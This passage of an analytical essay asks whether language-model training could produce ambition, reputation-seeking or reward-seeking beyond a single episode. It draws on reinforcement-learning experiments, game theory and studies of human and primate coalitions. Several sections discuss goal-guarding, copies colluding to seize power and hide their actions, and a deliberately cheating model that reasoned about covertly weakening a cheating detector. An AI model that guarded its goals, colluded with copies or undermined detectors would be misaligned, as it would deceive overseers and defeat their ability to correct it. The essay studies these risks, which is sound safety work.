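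The experiment removes most of what makes up human reciprocity. The past self can't retaliate, and the agent can't see what it did a moment ago. The only part left is the chance to give something up now for a benefit later.

With a basic policy-gradient method and no outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect. This may seem odd, since cooperators collect more reward. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about policy gradients and says he is unsure of the details, but simple algebra resolves it in this environment. If an agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns p − 1 on average and defecting earns p − 0.5. Past cooperation raises both by the same amount, so defecting earns 0.5 more on average, whatever the value of p.

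Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop over many learners. After each interval, it ranked them by their latest reward, copied the best fifth over the worst fifth and slightly changed settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, and the rewards were unchanged. Yet with large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated with their future selves.

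The algebra also shows why an outer loop can do this. A learner that cooperates with probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per step, so one that cooperates 80% of the time averages −0.1 and one that cooperates 20% of the time averages −0.4. Either could gain at any given moment by defecting more, so selection within a learner favors defection. But the outer loop compares whole learners, so it favors the one that cooperates more. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

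Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop intervened after every step and used only one reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five cooperators, one of whom switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces a second learner with a copy of it. On the next step, the first defector scores −0.5 because of its earlier defection, while the second scores 0.5. The outer loop then replaces the worst learner, the first defector, with a copy of the best, the second defector, so there are still two defectors. If we follow the sums one step further, both defectors score −0.5, the three cooperators score 0, and the outer loop starts copying cooperators again.

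The researchers also tried to remove the effect with *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so a cooperator helps its competitors. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very short intervals, where cooperation could still reach 20%.

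The remedy failed in a more realistic setting. In a simulated news service, recommending an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked their recommendations used the service less. When Krueger and colleagues selected recommenders for accuracy with an outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Rotating the recommenders made no significant difference to these changes. The researchers suspect rotation doesn't suit this setting because the readerships become less alike, so a recommender that works for one may be wrong for another.

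Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if acting on it would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it at better than chance even with unlimited training. Their experiments show that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the reward. This matters for language models that undergo outer-loop selection, though the effect is probably smaller there because there are so few rounds. Carlsmith expects outer loops to select more weakly than gradient descent in many cases. The online essay *Non-myopia stories* similarly suggests that engineers who adjust a training set-up and keep whatever works are acting as a kind of outer loop, but perhaps one too weak to make a system care beyond its episode.

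### Cooperation by accident

Krueger and colleagues found one exception that needed no outer loop. It occurred with Q-learning, which estimates what each action is worth and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. To get this result, the researchers started the agent with an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without that setup, it always learned to defect.

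The agents that cooperated weren't planning ahead. They estimated each action's value as the average of all the rewards it had earned, and an agent that mostly repeats itself tries the two actions under different conditions. It does most of its cooperating during cooperative stretches, where cooperation earns about 0, and most of its defecting during selfish stretches, where defection earns about −0.5. Cooperation's average therefore includes the benefit of good conditions that earlier actions created. In the runs where agents kept cooperating, the two estimates stayed close together at about −0.07.

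Economists have studied the same thing because companies use learning algorithms to set prices, and algorithms that learn to cooperate may keep prices high. In simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners often cooperated, but in cycles, and they couldn't have been retaliating because they had no memory of earlier play. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that learners without memory have no fully cooperative equilibrium, and describes their partial cooperation as an artefact. Its main result is a proof that Q-learners can learn to cooperate when they can respond to the previous round.

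Later work also supports this. In simulations in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion: Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall* (2024), cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 made cooperation much rarer over a range of payoffs. Geng and colleagues found that one-shot learners can get stuck cooperating frequently, but only while their rate of random experimentation is below 1 − √(c/b), where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If b is four times c, that limit is 50%. Above the limit, the learners discover that defecting gives them a higher payoff.

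Accidental cooperation of this kind is poor evidence that language models will come to care about later episodes. It depends on a learner that misjudges its options, and developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods. Agents trained with those methods defected in Krueger's test. The cooperation does show, however, that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

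### Reward for this episode, or for every copy?

The experiments so far were about incentives. A separate question is whether a capable model that had learned in training to pursue reward would also want reward outside its own episode.

Training may not produce a model that seeks reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward for fetching pizza and still want only the pizza. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an online essay about policy-gradient training, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* similarly objected that an AI rewarded for collecting stamps would learn to repeat whatever had brought in stamps before, without planning to maximize anything. Another commenter replied that a system able to plan would do better and therefore win out. Researchers have begun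 to measure how far real models pursue reward, for example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

A model that pursues reward may want it only for the current episode (an *on-episode reward-seeker*) or also for other episodes or other copies of itself (a *beyond-episode reward-seeker*). The 2026 essay on reward-seekers mentioned earlier argues that beyond-episode seekers are much more dangerous. To seize power, an on-episode seeker would have to succeed within a single episode or win over copies that each care only about their own reward. Copies of a beyond-episode seeker already share an aim, so they could work together and hide what they were doing. They might also want more than developers were willing to give.

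The essay argues that reinforcement learning favours on-episode seekers when episodes affect each other. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and a separately graded episode then asks for an honest account. An on-episode seeker confesses because the second episode rewards honesty. A beyond-episode seeker may keep quiet so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, and lose reward as a result. Or suppose several copies work on the same software, each graded on its own part. A copy that stops to help the others will score worse, as Krueger's policy-gradient learners did when they cooperated. Training could also turn a beyond-episode seeker into an on-episode one quite easily, since both want reward and differ only in whose reward counts.

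The software example depends on how developers assign grades. If the whole team shares one reward, by Redwood Research's definition all the copies are in the same episode, and an on-episode seeker would help the other copies too. Teamwork in training therefore favours narrow motives only when developers grade each copy individually.

The essay also says that current training mostly keeps episodes separate. In that case the two kinds of seeker earn the same reward, so the model's starting point matters most, especially its idea of itself. The text it learned from refers to an AI system in the singular, by its product name, and developers then train a consistent character that all copies share. If this happens before most of the reinforcement learning, a model that learns to seek reward "for itself" may take "itself" to mean the weights, or even every model with that name, and so count reward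 for another conversation as its own.

There isn't much evidence that a system graded this way cares about later episodes. The essay cites a model that researchers had deliberately built to cheat in training. When they asked it to write instructions for a detector of cheating, it reasoned about how to weaken the detector without being obvious, although nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. As counterevidence, the essay notes that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

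Models' self-concepts also seem easy to change. In the test described in *models differ in identity propensities*, 15 models from six companies rated several identities they might switch to, including their weights. They gave nearly the same ratings to the weights identity and a paraphrase of it, so they were responding to more than the wording. The paper introduced in *the artificial self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different scale of identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. If so, a little training might be enough to remove a self-concept that covers every copy. But a system that starts out caring only about its own conversation could also drift toward such a self-concept.

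A beyond-episode seeker could protect its motive by behaving in training exactly as an on-episode seeker would. The essay calls this *goal-guarding* and argues that it is harder for a reward-seeker than for an AI that wants paperclips. Training never offers the paperclip AI a real chance at its goal, so that AI has little reason to deviate from the behaviour that protects it. A beyond-episode seeker constantly has chances to help another copy, and when helping lowers its own reward, training can correct the behaviour. On the other hand, it already tracks its graders closely, which goal-guarding requires.

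A model might also help its copies without caring about their reward. In *Non-myopia stories*, a stamp collector wants stamps only today. It reasons that yesterday's collector thought the same way, so if it prepares stamps for tomorrow, yesterday's collector probably prepared some for today. Ordinary training would still select against this reasoning whenever it lowered reward in the current episode.

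An essay on reward-seekers tentatively gives on-episode seekers a 55% probability, beyond-episode seekers that guard their goals 25%, and beyond-episode seekers that don't 20%, for a beyond-episode total of 45%. These probabilities are for near-future models and assume that one of the three kinds arises, so they don't estimate how likely reward-seeking is. They are judgments that rest partly on a guess that future training will involve more contact between episodes. If developers keep episodes separate, the argument for on-episode seekers is much weaker.

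### Do longer tasks and live use lengthen the episode?

Human ambition depended on payoffs that last beyond a single encounter, since nobody would spend ten years earning respect if it vanished every evening. Whether training lacks such payoffs depends partly on how long developers make the tasks.

They can lengthen the incentivized episode on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a language model up to three attempts at each task and had it write notes to itself in between. An action earned credit for its own attempt and, at a discount, for later ones:

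credit in attempt 1 = g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃

Here g is the reward from one attempt. If the first two attempts fail and the third earns 1, ordinary training gives the failures no credit, while this method gives the first attempt 0.36 and the second 0.6, ignoring any discount within an attempt. The 0.6 plays the same role as δ in the reciprocity formula. This method's success rates were higher than those of ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

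Yang and colleagues' model also learned to start slowly. Its success rate on Sokoban rose from 41% to 77% over repeated attempts, though part of that increase is automatic, because they counted a task as solved if any attempt so far had succeeded. Language models can evidently learn to use early attempts to prepare for later ones when training rewards it. But in these experiments they mostly gathered information about a puzzle or an opponent, and nobody's good opinion was at stake.

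A long business simulation comes closer to dealing with people who remember. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), models bought fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days and received one grade at the end. In most of the scenarios, customers who received short deliveries reduced their orders over the following weeks. Delivering 10% too little for three weeks could lose the wholesaler two-thirds of a customer's business. The model was therefore playing a repeated game with partners who retaliate, within a single episode.

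Only 3 of the 16 models did better on average than a fixed buying rule. A closer analysis covered 323 runs by nine of the models with customers of this kind. In 21% of these runs, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. In fewer than 4%, it also acted on this within three days by protecting all its customers. Those rates somewhat understate the models' foresight, because some models had protected most customers from early on. Still, a long task with a delayed grade clearly doesn't produce far-sighted behaviour by itself. But this test used finished models, and training on such tasks could change them. When Bansal and colleagues trained a smaller open model on records from the simulation, it stopped protecting customers about once per run instead of nearly six times, although the effect on profit remained uncertain.

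Long tasks make on-episode seekers more dangerous even if their motives stay the same. Carlsmith points out that a model with a month-long episode would have reason to support a takeover of the reward process if that would increase its reward within the month. Training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the more distant future. Carlsmith suspects that such training makes long-term aims somewhat more likely because the model gets used to thinking about remote consequences, though he calls part of this intuition very hazy.

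Developers who want a model to plan years ahead can't wait years for each reward, so they may grade its work now by what they expect it to achieve. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a programmer who scores new software features by how many users they will probably attract. A model that learns to predict those scores may come to aim for growth that would come long after its episode ends. Carlsmith doesn't count this as a longer incentivized episode, because the reward depends on a forecast and not on what actually happens. People may have something similar built in, if the brain rewards them in advance for plans that others would admire.

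Training on live use raises a different problem, because the model's answers can affect its future users. If developers grade every answer immediately, the incentivized episode stays short. The incentive to shape future users is present but hidden, as it was for Krueger's learners without an outer loop. If developers instead graded a conversation by whether the user came back within 30 days, the episode would last 30 days, and making users dependent on the model could increase its reward. Developers might also run several versions at once and keep the one that retained the most users, which would create an outer loop much like the one in the simulated news service.

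A model's motives could also spread between episodes without further training. Copies of a model that work on long projects leave notes for one another, and the essay on reward-seekers suggests that these notes could gradually shift the copies from seeking reward within an episode to seeking it beyond the episode, after most safety tests are over. How often that happens would depend partly on whether developers read the notes.

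## Can a model build up a reputation or a rank?

A hunter who shares meat may never get any back from the family he fed. He can still benefit overall if other families hear about it and feed him when he falls ill. This is called indirect reciprocity. It requires people to learn how others have behaved, even if the same two people never meet again.

A simple formula gives how far word has to travel. Suppose that helping costs the giver c and brings the receiver b, and that people help anyone they don't know to be a refuser. Let q be the chance that a potential helper knows the record of the person asking. Over one turn as giver and one as receiver, a person who always helps ends up with b − c. A person who never helps pays nothing and still gets b from anyone who hasn't heard about him, which happens with probability 1 − q. Helping therefore does better when

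b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund published this condition in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). If a helper gives up 1 and receives 4, he ends up with 3. A refuser gets 3.6 if one person in ten knows his record, but only 2 if half of them do. The two do equally well at q = 0.25, so generosity is the better strategy when more than a quarter of potential helpers know who has been generous, as they easily would in a gossiping village but not in a crowd of strangers.

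### Why the reasons for a refusal matter

The simplest way to keep a record is *image scoring*, which counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad. Suppose Ben refuses to help Carl, a known freeloader. Ben gets a bad mark, so Dora refuses to help him and gets a bad mark too. People also have a reason to help freeloaders to protect their own scores, and a group whose members help everyone is easy to exploit.

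According to *A tale of two defectors*, image scoring, which counts every refusal to help against a person, can't sustain cooperation once people sometimes make mistakes, but *standing* can. Under standing, a person who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation keeps their own good one. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, describe an analysis of 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging others and a rule for acting on the judgment. Only eight sustained cooperation and resisted invasion by the alternatives, and all eight treat a justified refusal differently from an unjustified one.

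Such rules are hard to apply because people have to know about Carl's past as well as Ben's. In laboratory games, players who had refused to give to a defector for good reason tended to give more in the next round, as if they expected the refusal to hurt their reputation anyway.

A reputation depends on how other people interpret a record, so a log that only counted a model's refusals would not be enough to establish one. A model that declined to help with a burglary would get the same count as one that refused to finish a spreadsheet for no good reason.

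### Eight years among the same neighbours

The best evidence on how reputation turns into rank over time comes from the Tsimane. *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* (von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues, 2019) followed the men of one village in 2009, 2014 and 2017. Each time, the men listed who had shared food with them or helped them hunt, fish or farm in the previous six months. About a third also ranked photographs of the others by respect and by influence in meetings.

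Higher-status men gained partners. With each step up a ten-level status scale, the odds that another man would name someone as a partner rose by about 6% (confidence interval 0% to 13%), or roughly 70% from the bottom level to the top. Other ties mattered more. Close kinship raised the odds by 81%, and men were far more likely to name someone who had named them.

The odds that a man's status would rise also went up by 20% (1% to 43%) for each extra step in the average status of his partners. Von Rueden and colleagues suggest that he may gain information, resources or backing from high-status partners, or that people may notice his good deeds more when he is beside someone everybody watches.

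The two effects reinforce each other. A young man who helps a respected neighbour clear a field may gain a little status, which makes more people want to work with him, and working with some of them can raise his status further. Older men also tended to gain status, whatever their strength or income. Men can gain status in these ways only because they live for years among people who remember them.

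At least among the Tsimane, however, standing compounds only weakly over a man's life. High status by itself led to no further gains, and if anything men drifted slightly back towards the average. Men whom many others had already named were also less likely to attract more partners. Von Rueden and colleagues think that cooperation between unequal men may help to keep a village fairly equal, because it raises the lower man's status.

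The study covered only about 70 men, and both status effects were of borderline statistical significance. The first effect also appeared in a single survey of another village. Following the same men over time makes it easier to tell causes from effects, but an unmeasured trait such as charm could still have brought a man both partners and respect.

### What carries over from one graded answer to the next

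A reward model usually has no record of earlier responses, so q is zero. The condition for indirect reciprocity, q > c/b, then fails however large the benefit, because c/b is always above zero. This is an inference from how reward models work, and it doesn't hold for every grader. For example, a person who rates one model's answers all afternoon may become suspicious of it.

A proof in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a very similar case. Two players meet once, one of them decides whether to help, and nobody else ever finds out. If V is everything the helper will earn later and δ is the discount factor, then

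helping is worth −c + δV
refusing is worth δV

V is the same in both lines because no later partner knows what happened, so refusing is better by exactly c, even if the game never ends.

Suppose a coding model admits that it never ran the program it wrote, and the admission lowers its score. The next grader won't trust it more for having been honest. If the model had instead falsely claimed a successful run and been caught, it would have lost reward on that answer, but the next grader wouldn't have trusted it less.

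When a false claim gets a low score, the training update makes similar claims less likely, and thousands of such updates build up habits in the model's weights. But a reputation or rank exists in other people's opinions. If Ana, the cook who can rescue a split sauce, moves to a city where nobody has heard of her, she keeps her skill but loses the deference she earned over the years. Each new grader in training likewise has no prior opinion of the model, so the model has no reputation to protect or repair.

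### Who would the reputation belong to?

For training to teach a system to look after its reputation, two links have to hold: its conduct must change its reputation, and its reputation must change its reward. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, express this as a chain of derivatives. With only one later encounter, it reduces to

effect of one more unit of help = −c + b × (extra help received per point of reputation) × (points of reputation gained per unit of help)

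Suppose giving a unit of help lowers a model's reward by 1 (c) and receiving one raises it by 4 (b). Suppose also that each unit given earns half a point of reputation, and each point brings 0.6 units of help in return. The total is −1 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2, so training would reinforce helping. If helping earns no reputation, or reputation brings no help, the total is −1. The later reward also has to fall within the same episode as the earlier act, or training won't reinforce the act for it.

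With a language model, it isn't obvious what would have the reputation. There are at least four candidates, and the links differ for each.

A model can build up a reputation within a single conversation. A user who catches a false claim in the second message will check the sixth more carefully. If developers reward the conversation as a whole, the user's distrust also lowers the reward for the second message, so a gradient links the model's conduct to its reputation. If they grade each message separately, earlier messages are only text in the prompt, and no gradient links the later distrust to them. Either way, the reputation usually disappears when the conversation ends.

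An agent with saved memory can keep a name for months. Li, Li and Zhou studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, when it had about 2.6 million registered agents (*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, 2026). They checked whether each agent's next ten posts moved closer to its most popular recent posts and away from its least popular ones. On average the posts did neither, and randomly shuffling the votes barely changed the results.

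Rank on Moltbook didn't last either. The few accounts that stood out in the network of comments changed from day to day. When Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking for influential users or notable posts, only 15 drew any comments, and only one drew valid recommendations.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a more hierarchical network. A small minority of agents held most of the followers, and follower counts had a correlation of 0.43 with karma, the site's running reputation score. This is compatible with the previous finding, since an account can keep its followers after the conversation has moved on. But the correlation can't show that agents changed their behaviour to earn followers or karma.

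Votes on a site like this don't update an agent's weights, so the agent could adapt only through its notes. Developers could connect reputation to weight updates by training an agent across many sessions with the same partners and rewarding the whole series. The method Jiang and colleagues used to pass credit between attempts at a puzzle could do this in principle.

A *set of weights* acquires a record when developers test it and when outsiders place it on a leaderboard. This record is the closest thing a model has to rank, because a model near the top may attract more users and stay in service longer. All copies of the model share the record, so one copy's misconduct can harm the rest. But the record mostly affects which models developers keep (outer-loop selection). Unless developers train on leaderboard position, it produces no gradient to reinforce the particular answers that earned it.

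A product name lasts longer than any set of weights. People may distrust a chatbot because of something an earlier version did, much as they might avoid a restaurant that has since changed its chef. The company loses business, and its staff may decide to reward different behaviour when they train the next model. The name's reputation could also affect that model through its training text. If the model learns to predict text in which people complain about its predecessor, it may pick up an idea of how an assistant with that name behaves. Reputation would then shape its conduct through training, but the training would reward it for predicting the text accurately, not for improving its name.

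Even where both links exist, networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may not learn them. In Lin's game, small networks gave resources to strangers, who then rated them publicly. Each rating affected how other strangers treated the network, which affected what those strangers did and how others rated them. With four standard or reputation-based methods, the networks learned to treat everyone alike in every test that required telling partners apart. A method that built its own model of the other players and traced the effects through it reached 99% of the return from full cooperation.

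Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, had more success with simple Q-learners on a grid, but only when the learners updated slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. The reward rule itself also encouraged the learners to benefit others, because each learner's reward included more of its neighbours' payoffs when the neighbourhood had a good reputation. Neither experiment used language models, which have already been trained on a lot of human writing about trust and might learn the connection sooner.

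Of the three outcomes the analogy might predict, open-ended ambition probably requires lasting standing, but a wish for approval doesn't, since one kind word can satisfy it. Most current training seems to give models no lasting standing. The most likely substitute is a long episode in which a model shares a reward with partners who remember what it did earlier.

### What model agents do with gossip

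Language models can respond to reputation without further training. Zhu and colleagues put eight models from 2024 and 2025 in a game where one agent could accept a loss to give another a larger gain. No pair met twice. In one version, the recipient published a comment on the donor that all the donor's later partners could read. In the other, the prompt stated that nobody else would learn of the choice. The figures are averages over five runs, and the prompt stated that the game would continue indefinitely.

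| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The lower figures in the last column are rough because those models' results varied a lot between runs, but the general pattern is clear and fits the theory. When gossip is accurate, a donor who gives up c now can expect b on its next turn as recipient, so helping can be worthwhile if δb is at least c. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ in the prompt, the models generally helped less, especially the reasoning models. In games with a known last round, where the theory predicts no cooperation, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip,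 while some of the chat models kept helping.

The agents also had to understand the gossip. When the researchers replaced comments with just a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew which digit was good, and several models did worse even then. The full comments were fairly resistant to abuse, since most models still earned more than a pair of cheats who praised each other and slandered everyone else.

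Other tests have been less encouraging. In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation produced significantly less cooperation than repeated meetings between the same agents. Adding information about how a partner had earned its record made the results slightly worse, although in theory a judge needs that information to recognise a justified refusal. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between theory and behaviour in how language models judge members of a group. In their theory, cooperation is most stable if people help when everyone else in the group has a good reputation and hold back when even one member has a bad one. Models given more social information became more punitive but still didn't follow the whole rule.

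### Did the prompt do it, or the training?

The models had the same weights in both columns of the gossip table. Training gave them the ability to reason about reputation, but the prompt caused the difference between the columns. Both versions of the prompt included an instruction to be self-interested and far-sighted, and the gossip version added that comments would stay on a permanent public log. An agent that protects its reputation under those instructions is playing the game well, but it may not care about its reputation after the game ends.

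People also respond to being watched: Nowak and Sigmund report that many players more than double their giving when others will hear about it, though some still give when nobody will. Six of the eight models gave nothing in that situation, but the comparison is unfair to them because the prompt had told them to care only about their own payoff. GPT-4o mini still helped 36% of the time, which suggests it was already disposed to help. We can't tell from the experiment whether that disposition came from human writing or from later training on approval, and being willing to help strangers in secret is quite different from wanting standing.

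*SODE* (2026) distinguishes between whether an agent treats partners differently according to their reputation and whether it behaves differently when its own choice will be recorded. The second, which the paper calls image concern, is closer to ambition. Researchers could test whether training can produce it by training two copies of one model on the same tasks. One copy's partners would remember its conduct, and it would receive a single reward for the whole series. The other copy's partners would start afresh each time. Both copies would then get unrelated work in which reputation earned nothing. If only the first copy kept trying to improve its reputation, training would have created the motive.

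Developers could also produce reputation-seeking behaviour without training models to want a reputation. Suppose a company gives its agents permanent accounts and tells them that customer ratings decide which agent gets the next job. An agent instructed to win as much work as possible would then have a reason to manage its ratings, honestly or otherwise. A public score alone may not be enough. Agents on Moltbook had votes and karma but mostly ignored them, perhaps because votes didn't bring them anything they had been told to want.

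## Does ambition need allies and rivals?

Reputation also affects who takes a person's side in a quarrel. Suppose Max, Ed and Jo all want first choice of the meat. Max has a fighting strength of 10, and Ed and Jo have 4 each. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, borrow a formula from the theory of warfare for the strength of one side in a fight:

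strength = average strength of the members × (number of members)²

A side's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the strength of both sides together. Alone, Ed beats Max 4/14 of the time, or 29%. Ed and Jo together have a strength of 4 × 2² = 16, so they win 16/26 of the time, or 62%. If they split the prize evenly, each can expect 31% of it, slightly more than from fighting alone. Ed has a stronger reason to recruit Jo quickly, because if Max does so first, Max's side will have a strength of 28 and Ed will win only one fight in eight.

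Now suppose that any two of Jo, Max and Ed can beat the third and divide 12 portions of meat however they like. No division is safe, because if Jo has any meat, Max and Ed can both gain by uniting and taking it, and the same is true of Max's share and Ed's. Someone whose position depends on allies therefore has to keep working to maintain it, which may be one reason why ambitious people don't relax once they reach the top.

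### What allies do for other primates

Male crested macaques, monkeys from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, sometimes gang up on one another. Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, recorded 128 such coalitions among 28 males and tracked each male's rank for the next 120 days. Males who had joined a coalition later ranked higher than expected, and their targets ranked lower. In 69% of coalitions, every attacker already outranked the target. The largest effects came from the 13% in which every attacker ranked below the target.

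The gap between attackers and targets was widest 10 to 30 days after the fight and then faded. Higher-ranking males were also more likely to father the 19 infants conceived during the study. The researchers tested the two steps separately, so the evidence that coalitions lead to offspring is indirect.

Male chimpanzees can benefit from friends even without rising in rank. In *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees*, Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 conceptions with known fathers at Gombe in Tanzania. They counted each male's strong ties, meaning the other males he spent more time with than average in small parties. A male with one standard deviation more strong ties had 63% higher odds of fathering a given infant (confidence interval 19% to 123%), after adjusting for age, rank and kinship with the mother. Pairs with stronger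 ties were also more likely to fight on the same side.

Low-ranking males also did better if they had a strong bond with the alpha male, who may tolerate his friends' mating. Among males below the alpha, rank made no clear difference. *Fitness Benefits of Coalitionary Aggression in Male Chimpanzees* (Gilby, Brent and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study at Gombe, found an advantage for males whose coalition partners did not form coalitions with each other. Jo is in that position when Max and Ed are enemies, because both need her.

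Alliances don't always help in this way. Dal Pesco, Trede and colleagues (2022), in *Male–male social bonding, coalitionary support and reproductive success in wild Guinea baboons*, followed 30 males in Senegal. Males with strong bonds backed each other in fights more often, but the males with the strongest bonds fathered fewer offspring. These baboons have no clear male hierarchy, and females have a large say in whom they live with, so a male may do better by spending his time with them.

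The pursuit of rank doesn't require allies either. According to *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, in most primates that live in groups with several adults of each sex, the alpha male gets his position by beating the others one at a time. Rivals are harder to do without, since holding a high rank requires someone to outrank. So by the first of the three tests for a missing feature, ambition needed rivals, while allies probably changed the form it took in humans.

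### How a hierarchy can turn into one alliance

Gavrilets and colleagues asked how a group of unequal fighters could become equals. In their model, each individual has an *affinity* for every other, a number that starts at zero and can rise or fall. Fights break out between random pairs. Each bystander has a 50% chance of noticing a fight and may then help one side. The chance of helping someone is 5% at zero affinity and rises towards 100% as affinity grows. The warfare formula then determines who is likely to win.

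After the fight, affinities change as follows in the standard version of the model:

| Relationship in the fight | Change in affinity |
|---|---|
| Fellow winners | +1 |
| Fellow losers | +0.5 |
| Opponents | −0.5 |

In the model, alliances form without anyone planning them or calculating what they are worth. If Ed and Jo fight Max together, they like each other more whether they win or lose, and both like Max less. They are then more likely to help each other next time. These affinities fade with time, so an alliance lasts only if its members keep fighting on the same side.

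A slight increase in group size, attention to other people's fights or length of memory could take the group from no alliances to at least one whose members always supported each other. Members of the same alliance had similar success, however well they fought. But success could differ greatly between alliances, so alliances alone didn't make the group equal.

Equality also required the young to inherit the friendships of a parent or role model. Larger alliances won more fights, so their members had more offspring or imitators, who joined the same alliance. Within several generations, one alliance could include everybody. In some runs it then broke up because no outsiders were left and members could fight only each other.

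*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) reached a similar result from different assumptions. Its agents want to dominate and resent being dominated. As they become able to gossip, their resentment leads them to form coalitions against whoever is dominant, until the group as a whole suddenly becomes dominant.

In both models the competitive individuals stay competitive. Gavrilets and colleagues hold the rate at which individuals start fights constant, so their egalitarian group quarrels as much as their hierarchy did. The models show how coalitions could change the outcome of competition, but they can't show that this happened in ancient groups.

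### Foragers against would-be chiefs

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm had proposed something similar for real people. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he argued that in egalitarian societies, followers dominate their leaders. A later chapter, *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, argues that hunter-gatherers are just as inclined to hierarchy as people in chiefdoms or states. They look equal because the rest of the band unites against anyone who tries to boss others about. Its members may criticise, shun, expel or, in serious cases, kill him.

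Language would have helped, because a man can bully people one at a time in private, and his victims need a way to tell the others. Weapons would also have helped, since a spear lets a weak man kill a strong one from a distance.

This kind of restraint could have changed human nature. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, explains that an alliance able to kill the strongest man in the group could kill anybody. Anyone with a reputation for selfishness or troublemaking was then in danger, which would have favoured people who followed the rules and cared about fairness.

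Wrangham also lists weaknesses in Boehm's account. Theorists had not worked out when subordinates gain by killing an alpha male, who may be useful to them. Nobody knows how often people carried out such killings in the distant past. Chimpanzees also sometimes kill members of their own group, yet they haven't become noticeably fair-minded. Wrangham answers this last problem by arguing that only humans can talk well enough to plan a killing that is safe for the killers.

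Other critics doubt that these societies are equal. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven respects, including leadership, gender and reproduction. They attribute what equality there is to people looking after their own status, food and independence. People do this by levelling, but also by demanding a share of food and moving away. *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* suggests that Ice Age hunter-gatherers deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality, perhaps with the seasons.

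There is much stronger evidence that outsiders step into disputes than that they brought down ancient tyrants. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues found punishment by people other than the victim in about 94% of 60 largely nonindustrial societies. That figure covers offences of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often groups punish the powerful.

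If Boehm is even partly right, coalitions helped ambitious people by giving them a way to rise that didn't depend on strength, but also restrained them by making it dangerous to rise by bullying. In *Zoon Politikon*, Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2018) accordingly argue that power among our ancestors rested on the ability to persuade and to lead creatively. An ambitious person had to win people over without alarming them.

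### A grader that cannot take sides

A reward model gains nothing when a language model scores well, so the language model has nothing to offer in return for its support. Flattery may raise a score, but it doesn't make the reward model an ally. A person who wins a fight alongside someone is more likely to help them again, whereas a reward model scores the next answer with the same weights as before, unless developers retrain it in the meantime.

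When the grader scores each answer separately, the model also has no rivals in training. It gets no practice in recruiting supporters or dividing opponents, and no reward for doing either.

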